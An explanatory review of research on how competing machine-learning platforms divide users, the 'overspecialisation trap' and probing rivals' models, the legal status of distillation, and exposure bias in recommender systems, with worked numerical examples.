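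The platforms' first predictions determine which division they reach. If they start at 0 and 1.5, the group at 1 joins the second platform, and the market settles in division A. If they start at 0 and 3, that group joins the first platform instead, which leads to division B. Finding the division with the lowest total loss is computationally hard in general, so platforms that only react to their current users can't be expected to find it.

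*Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, Curmei and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose better starting models. The method picks one user at random and builds the first model around that person's preferences. It then measures everyone's loss and picks a second user to build the next model around, with probability proportional to that user's loss, so badly served users are more likely to be picked. This repeats until there are enough models.

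In the three-group example, this method would build one of its two models around a user at 6 about 88% of the time, and the platforms would then settle in division B. If it picked both users at random, it would include a user at 6 only 19% of the time.

The method generalises k-means++, an established way to choose starting points for k-means. For k-means++, the expected loss at the start is at most 8(2 + log k) times the lowest possible. With two models the factor is about 21.5, so the guarantee allows an outcome as bad as division A. Bose and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a wider range of loss functions, and another for a version that protects demographic groups by giving people in smaller groups a higher chance of selection.

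They tested the method on predicting commute times from US census data and on film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. Models that started this way improved faster and ended with a lower loss, while those with other starting points tended to get stuck. On the census task, always picking the worst-served user worked well with fewer than ten models, but did worse than picking at random with many more.

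However, the method assumes that one provider designs all the models. A company with several music apps could use it, but rival companies don't usually plan their starting models together. A new company may also imitate a successful rival instead of looking for the people whom existing companies serve worst.

### Learning from one user at a time

The argument that total loss never rises depends on every retraining step lowering a platform's average loss. But a platform may update its model after each user, and an update that suits one unusual user can make the model worse for others. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, asked whether the process still converges.

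In Su and Dean's model, each arriving user picks the best platform with probability 1 − ζ (zeta) and a random one with probability ζ. The chosen platform then adjusts its model slightly to lower its loss for that user. Su and Dean prove that if these adjustments shrink over time at a suitable rate, the models converge to a point where no small adjustment would lower users' average loss. As with k-means, this point may not be the best one.

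The proof must account for how each change to a model affects who chooses it next. Anyone who switches because of a tiny change was already almost indifferent between two platforms, so their switch has almost no effect on the average loss. A platform can therefore reduce the average loss without knowing anything about its rivals' models or users.

Random choices also give each learner some data about people it wouldn't otherwise attract. If three platforms are equally popular and users choose at random 30% of the time (ζ = 0.3), then 30% of each platform's data comes from a random sample of the whole population. Random choices thus provide some exploration, although the users who make them get worse service.

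Su and Dean used simulations with MovieLens ratings and census data on employment to compare separate learners with learners that all trained on every user's data. When users chose well, separate learners gave them a lower average loss because each could specialise, despite having less data. When users chose mostly at random, sharing data was better. On the census data, adding platforms raised each platform's accuracy on its own users but lowered its accuracy on the whole population. Accuracy on the whole population sometimes fell as training continued.

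### When rivals become more alike

If users benefit from differences between learners, they may lose out when those differences shrink. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) extended the earlier simulation by letting platforms buy data. When a learner was uncertain about a user, its platform could offer that user a discount in return for their data. The researchers used 18 learners and seven datasets, and varied how much data each platform could buy.

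Buying data made the average learner more accurate. On the Postures dataset, accuracy rose from 40.5% with no purchases to 46.4% with the largest budget. But users usually experienced lower accuracy from the platforms they chose. On a dataset about insurance customers, it fell from 87.5% to 81.4%.

The reason is that the learners became more alike. On Adult Income, a measure of how much their predictions varied fell by half. Suppose two platforms each make correct predictions for a different half of the population. Their average accuracy is 50%, but well-informed users can always choose the platform that is correct for them. If both platforms buy data and become correct about the same 70% of people, their average accuracy rises to 70%, but the accuracy users get falls from 100% to 70%, because both platforms are wrong about the other 30%.

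These results come from simulations, and there were exceptions. On two of the image datasets, users' accuracy rose slightly when they were only weakly informed. The measure also leaves out the value of the discounts.

Better models can have the same effect without any purchases. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) studied platforms that choose models to win as many users as possible. They looked at equilibria, where no platform can gain users by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

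In a version of their simplest example, three music apps each choose one kind of song to play to new listeners, 60% of whom want pop and 40% jazz. At first the apps can't tell listeners apart. Two play pop and get 30% of listeners each, and the third plays jazz and gets 40%, so everyone can find an app that suits them.

Now suppose all three apps learn to distinguish two equally common types of listener. In the first type, 60% want jazz, and in the second, 80% want pop. An app with no rivals could use this information to reduce its error rate from 40% to 30%. With three apps competing, two play jazz to the first type and one plays pop, so all of these listeners still have an app that suits them. All three play pop to the second type, because an app that switched to jazz would win only 20% of these listeners instead of a third. The jazz fans in the second type, who make up 10% of all listeners,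 no longer have an app that suits them. Better information has therefore raised the error rate that users experience from zero to 10%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with two options and m equally popular platforms, a minority goes unserved if it makes up less than 1/m of the users whom the platforms can't tell apart. More competition therefore protects smaller minorities, but better models can remove that protection. Further improvement would eventually help, since platforms that predicted each person's taste perfectly would leave no such minority. In simulations with a standard set of photographs, features that were better for a single model sometimes led to more errors for users under competition.

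Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that every platform has the same information about users, as might happen if they all adapt the same pretrained model. Their platforms also look for gaps in the market, whereas those in Dean and colleagues' theory only try to serve their current users better.

More recent work on large language models also finds that competition doesn't always produce variety. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who decide which capabilities to invest in. Developers with similar costs tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths can specialise. In one example with two capabilities, two developers specialise when each is four times as productive as the other at improving a different capability. This specialisation comes from differences in costs, not from whose data a learner receives. *Market Games for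 Generative Models* (2026) studies a market in which platforms license models from other companies, and shows that adding platforms or models doesn't necessarily improve variety or users' welfare.

Some evidence also suggests that real rivals are alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar architectures may be the causes. But part of this correlation would arise even if the models had nothing in common. Two forecasters whose guesses vary independently around 50% will both be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will be correlated. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models would diverge if they learned mainly from their own users.

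### Is the division good for users?

Dean and colleagues conclude, fairly favourably, that a small group that a single platform would serve badly and lose may find a rival that comes to suit it. In the three-group example, the group at 6 has a loss of 24.5 with one platform, 16.7 in the poor division and zero in the good one.

Dean and colleagues also prove that adding a platform can lower total loss. If a platform's model isn't ideal for all its users, splitting it into two identical platforms with half the users each creates an unstable arrangement, and a small disturbance then leads to one with lower total loss. They simulated this with 50 groups, starting with two platforms and splitting one at a time until there were as many platforms as groups. Total loss fell, but some groups ended up worse off. In the example, the group at 1 is also worse off under both divisions, because a single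 platform's prediction happens to suit it almost perfectly.

Total loss still weights groups by their size, so even the best division may leave a very small group with a very high loss.

Some people may object to division even when it lowers everyone's loss. In a simulation with California census data, Dean and colleagues modelled three learners that predicted commute times for six racial groups. The learners weren't given anyone's group, but each group still ended up with a single learner. The researchers acknowledge that lower loss may not outweigh the harms of segregation in every setting. Separate news services or lenders for different races could be much more troubling than separate music apps for different tastes, which seem harmless.

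The favourable conclusion also depends on judging each platform by the people who use it. In division B, the better of the two, the platform that predicts 6 has an observed loss of zero and a full-population loss of 27.45. Neither platform in division A has a full-population loss above 4.05. So the division that is better for users contains the platform that would be worst for everyone else. This doesn't matter while people can easily choose the right platform, but it does if they choose badly or the other platform closes.

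Specialisation is useful in this example because no single prediction can suit people at 0, 1 and 6. A model that could tell the groups apart would suit everyone, as in the opera example, and users would gain nothing from being divided between platforms. Narang and colleagues studied whether competing platforms would find such a model when one exists.

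## Can a platform become unable to serve anyone but its own users?

Narang and colleagues prove that a platform can end up with a model that fits its own users perfectly and fails almost everyone else, even when one model could do reasonably well across the whole population. They call this the *overspecialisation trap*. Because the platform serves other people badly, it never receives their data, and without that data it can't improve for them. Their paper, which appeared at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, also proposes probing as a way out.

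### What loyalty does to a platform's data

Users in the model arrive one at a time. With probability τ, each picks the platform they are loyal to. Otherwise, they pick the one with the lowest loss for them. Only the chosen platform then updates its model. Loyalties are fixed from the start, so platforms cannot change them.

Suppose 20% of people are loyal to a platform, its model is the best one for 10% of people, and τ is 0.7. Loyalty then brings in 14% of all visits and quality another 3%, so more than four fifths of the platform's training data comes from loyalty-driven visits.

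The learning method comes from Su and Dean. In their model, users sometimes chose at random, which gave every learner some data about the whole population. Loyal users also ignore quality, but they keep going to the same platform, so their visits don't give every learner such data.

Under conditions close to Su and Dean's, Narang and colleagues first prove that the models converge, with probability 1, to the set of points where the slope of the total loss is zero. Each platform responds only to its own users, but on average their combined updates move in the direction that reduces total loss fastest. Convergence isn't guaranteed in general, because learners with separate objectives can cycle forever.

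Because total loss counts only the platform that each person uses, a low total guarantees nothing about how a platform would serve anyone else.

### The overspecialisation trap

The proof of the trap uses two platforms and two groups. Each user has a number x, and the platform predicts a response y. For instance, x could measure how operatic a recording is compared with the average, and y how much the user would enjoy it. The values of x are spread evenly between about −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them a variance of 1.

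A fraction a of users are opera lovers, who respond with y = Cx, where C is a large positive slope. Everyone else likes a recording slightly less the more operatic it is, so for them y = −x. Opera lovers are loyal to platform 1 and everyone else to platform 2. Each platform can fit only one slope, θ, and predicts θx for every user, so a user whose true slope is s has an average loss of (s − θ)².

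Suppose opera lovers make up 1% of users (a = 0.01) and C = 9. The best single slope is the population average, 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.90. The table compares it with the slope that suits each group exactly.

| Model | Slope | Loss, opera lovers | Loss, everyone else | Full-population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −0.90 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Opera lovers' specialist | 9 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
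| Majority's specialist | −1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

If both platforms start with the best single model and τ is 0.7, platform 1's loyal opera lovers raise its slope slightly, and platform 2's loyal users lower its slope slightly. Opera lovers who choose by quality then prefer platform 1, and everyone else who chooses by quality prefers platform 2. From then on, platform 1 receives data only from opera lovers, and its slope climbs to 9. Training reduces its observed loss from 98 to zero but raises its full-population loss from 0.99 to 99.

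To show that this outcome is the only possible one, Narang and colleagues consider where the users who choose by quality could go. Members of a group all have the same slope, so they always agree on which platform is better. That leaves four possible arrangements:

- **Everyone who chooses by quality uses platform 1.** Platform 2 then has only loyal majority users, so its slope is exactly right for them. The rest of the majority would switch to it.
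- **Everyone who chooses by quality uses platform 2.** Platform 1 then has only loyal opera lovers and suits them exactly, so the other opera lovers would switch.
- **The groups swap**, with each going to the platform that the other is loyal to. If τ is above 1/2, loyal users still have enough influence to make each platform better for its own loyal group, so both groups would switch back.
- **Each group goes to the platform it is already loyal to.** Nobody has a reason to move.

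The theorem covers any τ of at least 1/2, but the proof in the appendix works only if τ is above 1/2. At 1/2, the swap gives both platforms the same slope, −0.90. Neither group then has a reason to switch back, so the argument against the third arrangement fails.

The damage has no upper limit (Theorem 2). For any two positive numbers, there is a market where the best single model has a full-population loss no higher than the smaller number, but training takes one platform to a loss at least as high as the larger. The example above is the market constructed in the proof for 1 and 99.

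The proof reaches extreme ratios by making the niche extremely small, so "no upper limit" is less alarming than it sounds. In this family of examples, the opera platform's full-population loss is 1/a times that of the best single model, where a is the opera lovers' share of the population. The ratio is 100 if they are 1% of the population, but only 5 if they are 20%, and 2 if they are half. A ratio of a million requires an audience of one person in a million. The majority's platform does almost as well as the best single model, with a loss of 1 against 0.99. In this example, then, the trap is severe for small platforms and negligible for a platform that already serves nearly everyone.

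### Is anyone worse off?

In the final arrangement every user has a loss of zero, because opera lovers use the opera platform and everyone else uses the other one. If both platforms adopted the best single model instead, the average loss would rise to 0.99. Almost all of that increase would fall on the opera lovers, whose loss would rise to 98. The best single model has an excellent full-population loss, but it achieves this by serving the opera lovers, who are 1% of people, very poorly.

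The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. The theorem doesn't cover τ below 1/2, where more than one outcome may be stable. Suppose τ is 0.3, platform 1 starts with a slope of −1, and platform 2 starts with a slope of 0. Majority users who choose by quality go to platform 1, where they outnumber its loyal opera lovers by about 230 to one. Opera lovers who choose by quality go to platform 2, which is slightly less bad for them. The formulas in Narang and colleagues' appendix show where this swapped arrangement settles.

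| Outcome at τ = 0.3 | Slopes of platforms 1 and 2 | Full-population losses | Average loss users experience | Average loss, opera lovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has its own specialist | 9 and −1 | 99 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups swap | −0.96 and −0.77 | 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.98 | 97 |

The swapped outcome is close to ideal by full-population loss, since both platforms do almost as well as a single slope can. But neither platform is any use to opera lovers, the one group served badly, and someone who looked only at full-population loss would miss this.

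Full-population loss measures how badly a platform would serve people if they used it. A high loss is therefore not a harm in itself, and it matters more in some circumstances than in others.

People may use a platform that doesn't suit them because their employer chose it or it was the default on their phone. In the model, users who choose by quality already know which platform is best for them, but real people often have to try one to find out. A majority user who tries the opera platform has an average loss of 100.

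However, misplaced users still give a platform data. Suppose that 2% of the majority are loyal to the opera platform and that τ is 0.7. They would outnumber the opera lovers there, and the platform's slope would settle at about 3.2 instead of 9. Its full-population loss would fall from 99 to about 18, but the opera lovers' loss would rise from zero to about 34. A platform gets no data from other kinds of users only when users have sorted themselves perfectly, which is also when its inability to serve those others does the least harm.

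Full-population loss also matters to a platform that wants to expand. Its logs contain no data on the people it hopes to attract, so its first version for them may be bad enough to drive them away again. The loss matters too when one provider has to serve everyone. If platform 2 closed, 99% of the population would depend on a model with a slope of 9. Platform 1 could retrain on their data, but only if they stayed long enough, and its slope would then move towards −0.90, making its predictions poor for the opera lovers instead.

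Much of this conflict comes from allowing each platform only one slope. As in the earlier opera example, a model that could tell the groups apart would serve everybody perfectly, here with one slope for each group. The opera platform would still lack the data to do this, because no majority users would be visiting it. Its predictions for them would depend on how the model was built. With two entirely separate slopes, the majority's slope would stay wherever it was when the last of them left. If that was zero, their loss would be 1, the same as with no information about their tastes. A model that instead applied its known users' slope to everyone until it had data to the contrary would predict a slope of 9 for the majority, with a loss of 100.

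A more flexible learner therefore removes the need to choose between groups, but it doesn't fill the gap in the data. This is the strongest case for worrying about overspecialisation, because the platform could serve outsiders without serving its own users any worse, and fails to do so only because it has never had outsiders' data.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A platform that can't observe outsiders may still be able to observe how its rivals treat them. Narang and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company could open an account with a competitor and look at the recommendations. Their two-stage method assumes that the platform can obtain features such as age or past viewing for a random sample of the whole population, but not those people's responses.

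1. Before training, the platform draws n sets of features from this sample. For each one, it asks one or more rivals for a prediction and stores the median of their answers as a *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the person's real response.
2. During training, the platform learns from its own users as before. In every round it also takes a step to fit one of the stored pseudo-labels, whether or not a user has visited. The probing weight, p, sets the size of these steps relative to those for real users.

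The median protects against a minority of bad answers. If five rivals predict 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 9 and 40, the median is 3.1, while the mean is 11.6.

Narang and colleagues prove that the models still converge with probing, but to a different point. Whether that point is better depends on the answers the probing returns. They identify four situations in which the average squared error of the pseudo-labels has a known upper limit, B. In the table, ε (epsilon) is the full-population loss of the best single model, r is a distance from that model, and R is the largest possible size of a user's features.

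| Situation | What the platform must know | What the rivals must be like | Whom it asks | Limit on error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most models are good | Nothing | More than half of all models are within r of the best single model | Everyone | 2R²r² + 2ε |
| One market leader | Which rival leads | The leader's full-population loss is at most ξ (xi) | The leader | ξ |
| Partial knowledge | A promising subset of rivals | More than half of the subset are within r of the best single model | The subset | 2R²r² + 2ε |
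| Known preferences | Which platform each kind of person prefers | Each fits its own loyal users as well as it can | That person's preferred platform | ε |

(The paper's own table leaves out the 2 before R²r², but the proof includes it.)

In the last situation, the platform can learn from its rivals even if all of them are overspecialised. It queries the opera service about opera lovers and the jazz service about jazz fans, then trains one model on all the answers. Each service does at least as well for its own loyal users as the best single model does, so the average error of the combined answers is at most ε.

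For squared error, if there are enough probes, the probing platform's full-population loss is with high probability at most

6B + (4 + 2/p)ε + λ‖θ*‖² + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n

Here θ* is the best single model, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small. More probes reduce the last term but not 6B, which comes from copying wrong answers. Narang and colleagues also calculate a sufficient number of probes. It grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by at least 16, although they say that far fewer can suffice in practice. A similar guarantee holds for classification, but there the term for wrong answers grows with the square root of their average loss, so small errors matter relatively more.

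With p = 1 and known preferences, the first two terms limit the loss in the opera example to about 12, compared with 99 without probing. We can also calculate the actual results if we assume plentiful probes and a negligible penalty.

| Probing weight, p | Opera platform's slope | Loss of its own users | Full-population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 4.05 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.43 | 88.9 | 1.21 |
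| 1 | −0.80 | 96.1 | 1.00 |

Probing produces the result the theorem guarantees, but it makes the platform nearly useless to the people who chose it. The opera lovers stay anyway, because platform 2, whose slope is −1, is slightly worse for them. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that a platform concerned with its existing users may prefer a smaller p, but in this example no value of p serves both groups.

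Probing has a very different result if the model can distinguish the platform's own users from the people it learns about second-hand and fit a separate slope for each group. The model then learns the missing slope of −1 and keeps the other at 9, so the platform serves everyone perfectly.

### What the simulations found

Narang and colleagues tested the trap and the remedy on three datasets of real people's responses, but they simulated the platforms and the users' loyalties and choices.

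In the Census task, five learners competed to predict whether each of 38,221 people in Alabama had a job, using 16 features such as age and education. Five learners also competed on the film task, which used 69,474 MovieLens users and the 200 films with the most ratings. In the third task, nine learners classified up to 30,000 Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

The MovieLens and Census datasets don't include platform loyalty, so the researchers assigned it. They used k-means to group people with similar features into five clusters and made each cluster loyal to a different learner. For the Amazon reviews, they assigned loyalty by product category, with one learner for each category.

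Without probing, some learners ended up much worse than a single model trained on everyone's data. In one set of Census runs, the worst learner was right about 47% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while the single model was right about 79% of the time. The trap appeared in these runs even though they used τ = 0.3, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

The researchers then let one learner probe, with τ at 0.7. The table shows that learner's performance over the full population without probing and with the heaviest probing tested.

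| Situation | Census accuracy | MovieLens squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Known preferences | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| One market leader | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
| Most models are good | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |
| Trained on everyone's data, for comparison | 79% | 2.95 |

Probing still helped when the learner sent some of its questions to a random rival instead of the right specialist. When two learners probed at once on the Census task, both came within about a percentage point of the model trained on everyone. The pattern also held when small neural networks replaced the linear models.

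These gains took very few questions. On the Census task, accuracy was about 68% with five probes, about 78% with 50 and about 79% with 100. However, the model had only 16 features, and a few dozen good examples can largely fit a model that small. The result therefore doesn't show how many questions a modern recommender or language model would need.

The absolute numbers also call for some caution. The Census test set was only 1% of the data, or about 380 people, so chance alone could move an accuracy of 78% by about four points. The 18-point improvement is much too large to be due to chance, but the remaining one-point gap could be. On MovieLens, if the ratings kept their usual scale of half a star to five stars, even the model trained on everyone was typically wrong by about 1.7 stars. Probing reduced the film recommender's error to near that level, which is still poor.

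The reported results also cover only the full population, so they don't show whether the probing learner got worse for the people who had chosen it, as the opera platform did. The Census results give some reason for optimism, because one linear model could predict correctly for 79% of the whole population, which suggests that the clusters didn't need very different models. But that figure is an average, and the general model could still work badly for a small group.

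### What probing can't supply

The simulations may exaggerate how hard it becomes for a platform to serve anyone but its own users, because clustering gives each learner loyal users who resemble one another and differ from everyone else in the features the model uses. Real users may be loyal to a music service because their family shares a subscription, which would give the service a more varied audience and a less specialised model. Loyalty is also fixed in the theory, although platforms may help to create it.

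The guarantees cover only linear models with convex losses. The neural network in the simulations had one hidden layer of 64 units and competed on one dataset, so its results are weak evidence about large systems. Narang and colleagues leave open whether the guarantees extend to deep networks.

A platform also needs a fair sample of everyone's features, including those of people who have never used it. Narang and colleagues consider this realistic, because film metadata and general demographics are often public, and a company building a language model can collect prompts from sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. But people choose whether to post on those sites, so some groups may be missing from the sample. The platform won't ask its rivals about a missing group, and the guarantee then won't apply to the full population.

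Probing also cannot supply knowledge that no rival has. In the swapped outcome, neither platform has a useful model for opera lovers, so neither would gain by probing the other about them. The market leader in the opera example has a low full-population loss of 1, but a platform that copied it would also copy its loss of 100 for every opera lover. Taking the median of several rivals' predictions helps only if most of them are right. Rivals that have learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, which could explain the correlated forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

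Answers also go out of date, because the method collects them only once, at the start, while real rivals and their users keep changing. A platform could repeat its questions during training, but its rivals might be probing it at the same time, and each would then be training on answers partly derived from its own. Narang and colleagues warn, without analysing the case, that this could cause instability similar to "model collapse", in which models trained on generated data get progressively worse.

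A company may have little incentive to probe a rival. In this model, even a perfect copy of a specialist can only equal it, so users who choose by quality have no reason to switch. Probing might still be useful as preparation for expansion or in case the rival closes, though the rival has an obvious reason to object.

### Are platforms allowed to do this?

Training a language model on another model's answers is a form of *distillation*, and companies already do it. Narang and colleagues cite Alpaca, a 2023 model that researchers trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This resembles the situation with one market leader.

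The leading companies' contracts now commonly forbid using their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, ban using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and extracting output automatically. Neither clause sets a minimum, so even 50 questions could break the rules. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, reports that the May 2026 version of xAI's terms bans both developing competing models and "distilling model data" (*xAI Terms of Service*, 2026). It also reports that Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit using its services to train competing models (ConductAtlas, 2026). *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as they stood in November 2025 and found that some were substantially stricter than others.

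It is less clear what the law adds to these contracts. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that copyright may not stop a company from learning from a rival's outputs, because the outputs may not qualify for copyright. OpenAI's terms also assign to users any rights the company has in the output, but still restrict what users may do with it. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks existing US laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop coordinated, state-affiliated copying on an industrial scale.

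US lawmakers have concentrated on foreign rivals. In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its main measures, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, are official assessments of "model extraction attacks", a public list of those responsible, and sanctions. As introduced, the bill targets "entities of concern" and calls training that follows the model owner's terms a legitimate research method, so a platform could probe a rival with its permission without violating the bill. The Center for Data Innovation argues that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service to define extraction, which would give private contracts a large role in determining what counts as an attack.

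The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a separate bipartisan proposal to have the government write guidance on defending against distillation.

Companies are also making probing harder. In October 2026, Anthropic said that industrial-scale distillation attempts had targeted its Claude models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's countermeasures, which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Such defences target much larger operations than the ones Narang and colleagues simulated, but a platform that wanted to learn about millions of people it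 doesn't serve might need to probe on that scale.

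## What does a model fail to learn about the users it keeps?

A platform's data has gaps even for the people who stay, because nobody can react to an item the recommender never showed them. Researchers call the resulting error *exposure bias*.

### Why the errors last

The gaps aren't random, so they do more harm than random gaps would. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, explain how they arise. People mostly choose things they expect to enjoy, and a recommender shows them things it predicts they will enjoy, so the log contains too many good reactions. A missing click may mean that the person dislikes the item or doesn't know it exists. Counting every missing reaction as a dislike can make a model look better than it is and favours items that are already popular.

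A small example shows how an error can become permanent. Suppose a user clicks on videos of genre A with probability 0.5 and videos of genre B with probability 0.6. The system shows one video of each genre, then always shows the genre with the higher observed click rate.

The chance that the user clicks on A but not on B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If that happens, the observed click rates are 100% for A and 0% for B. As the system shows more of A, A's rate falls towards 50%, but it can never reach zero because A already has one click. B's rate stays at 0%, so the system never shows B again.

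The user may also click on neither video at first, again with probability 0.2. If the system breaks ties at random, A then gets the first click about 45% of the time, and B disappears in the same way. The total chance of getting stuck with the worse genre is therefore at least 29%.

Retraining doesn't fix this. After 1,000 more videos, the system has an excellent estimate for A and the same wrong estimate for B. Its observed loss doesn't reveal the error, because almost every reaction in the log is to A. Overestimates are easier to correct, because the system shows more of a genre it overrates and the user's reactions bring the estimate down. When it underrates a genre, it stops receiving the reactions that would correct the estimate.

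A little exploration would solve the problem here. If the system used 5% of its slots for the genre with the lower observed rate, it would soon collect enough reactions to B to show that the user prefers it. When the system has already found the better genre, this exploration loses one click in every 200 videos, compared with one in every ten when the system is stuck with the worse genre.

Real recommenders don't usually stop showing a genre after one video. They can also learn whether a user likes it from similar users, but only if they have shown those users the genre.

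### Giving rare reactions more weight

A platform can correct some of this bias without showing anything new. *Inverse-probability weighting* gives each recorded reaction a weight of one divided by the probability that the system would show that item to that user. If the system had a one-in-five chance of showing someone a song, their reaction counts five times, to stand in for four similar people who never saw it. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) was an early use of this method on ratings. For N users, the estimated average reaction to an item is

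(1/N) × the sum, over everyone who saw it, of (reaction ÷ probability of seeing it)

Suppose a music service has 100 listeners and wants to know how many would play a new rock song. Of the 50 who are rock fans, 90% would play it, as would 30% of the other 50, so the true play rate is 60%. The system offers the song to each rock fan with probability 0.8 and to everyone else with probability 0.2. On average, 40 rock fans receive the offer and 36 play the song, while 10 other listeners receive it and 3 play it. The raw play rate is 39 out of 50, or 78%. Weighting each play by the inverse of the listener's offer probability counts the 36 plays 1.25 times each and the 3 plays five times each, which gives 60 plays for 100 listeners and matches the true rate.

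The method becomes unreliable when probabilities are very small. If the system offered the song to each of the other listeners with probability 0.02, it would reach about one of them, and that person's reaction would count 50 times. The estimate would be 95% if that person played the song and 45% if they didn't. It would be right on average over many repetitions, but the service makes the estimate only once.

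When the probability is zero, the method fails completely, because there is no reaction to multiply. The service would know that rock fans contribute 45 plays, but the other 50 listeners could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the log would be consistent with any average from 45% to 95%. Collecting more data in the same way would not narrow that range.

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states the requirement formally. An old system has *full support* for a new one if, for every user, it had some chance of showing every item the new one might show. Otherwise, the error depends on how people would have reacted to the items they had no chance of seeing, which the log doesn't record. A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring items has no chance of showing anything else, so it can't have full support for a system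 that might.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that methods based on weighting "can fail catastrophically" when the log has no reactions to some of the items a new system might show. It considers three remedies: limiting the items the new system may show, limiting how it may choose among them, and using a model to predict the missing reactions. The first two avoid the need for those reactions, while the third relies on predictions that can't be checked against the log.

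The platform also has to know the probabilities. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) assumes the platform recorded them when it made each recommendation. If it didn't, someone has to estimate them. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) described checking such estimates for exposure bias as an open problem.

The same limit applies to people who never use a platform, although these papers don't discuss them. They have zero probability of appearing in the log, so reweighting data from existing users can't represent them unless the two groups react alike. Exploration can't reach them either, so the platform would need other data, such as from surveys, free trials or probing.

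### What happens in simulations

The genre example has one user and two options. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the loop for 100 users, with ten new items added each round. Each user consumes one item per round, guided by the recommender's ranking and by a slightly inaccurate idea of what they would enjoy. The paper compares four common kinds of recommender with one that ranks items at random and an ideal one that knows every user's tastes.

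They measured how similar users' behaviour became by pairing each user with the person the recommender considered most like them, then dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often enjoy the same things, so they measured how far similarity exceeded its level under the ideal recommender.

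When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When retrained in every round, all four common recommenders made users too similar, and the excess kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their partner's.

Users' tastes never changed in this simulation, so the narrowing came entirely from what the recommenders showed. The recommenders that trained once had 50 rounds of data first and then ran for 50 rounds, while those that retrained started after ten rounds and ran for 90. Starting earlier with less data, rather than retraining, could therefore explain part of the difference. In a preliminary test, weighting reduced the excess similarity and made users better off.

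*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) built a more realistic simulation from two datasets of real consumption, Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It tested eight recommenders, retraining each one monthly over two simulated years.

Every time a simulated user chose an item, they took it from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*. Otherwise they chose for themselves from a mixture of popular items, their past favourites and unfamiliar items. The adoption rate ranged from 0 to 1.

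Earlier studies had disagreed about whether recommenders make each person's consumption more or less varied. Barlacchi and colleagues found that the answer depended on the comparison. At the end of the two years, people with higher adoption rates generally had more varied consumption, though the difference was clear on Last.fm and only slight on Amazon. But at any given adoption rate, variety fell over time.

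The study used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each person spread their consumption across items. The coefficient is 0 if the person consumed all their items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate.

| Adoption rate | Unevenness after one month | Unevenness after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Variety falls over time in both groups, but someone who looks only at the last column will conclude that recommendations increase it, because 0.50 is lower than 0.60.

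Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent increase illusory. Variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. To find out what recommendations do, we need to compare people who follow them with people who don't, and that comparison favours the recommenders. The fall over time may come partly from the rule for independent choices, which often leads people back to their past favourites.

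The measure may also contribute. If it covers a person's whole history, as the paper's definition implies, it can rise while their habits stay the same. Someone who every month plays a favourite artist three times and three new artists once each scores 0.25 after one month and 0.47 after a year. The measure also does not reflect how many different things a person consumes, so someone who plays two artists equally often gets the same score as someone who plays 100 equally often.

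The results for whole communities depended heavily on the recommender. On Amazon, SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient for total purchases from 0.71 when no users adopted it to 0.95 when all did, so most sales went to a few products. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm, where ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices, directed some listening towards less popular artists.

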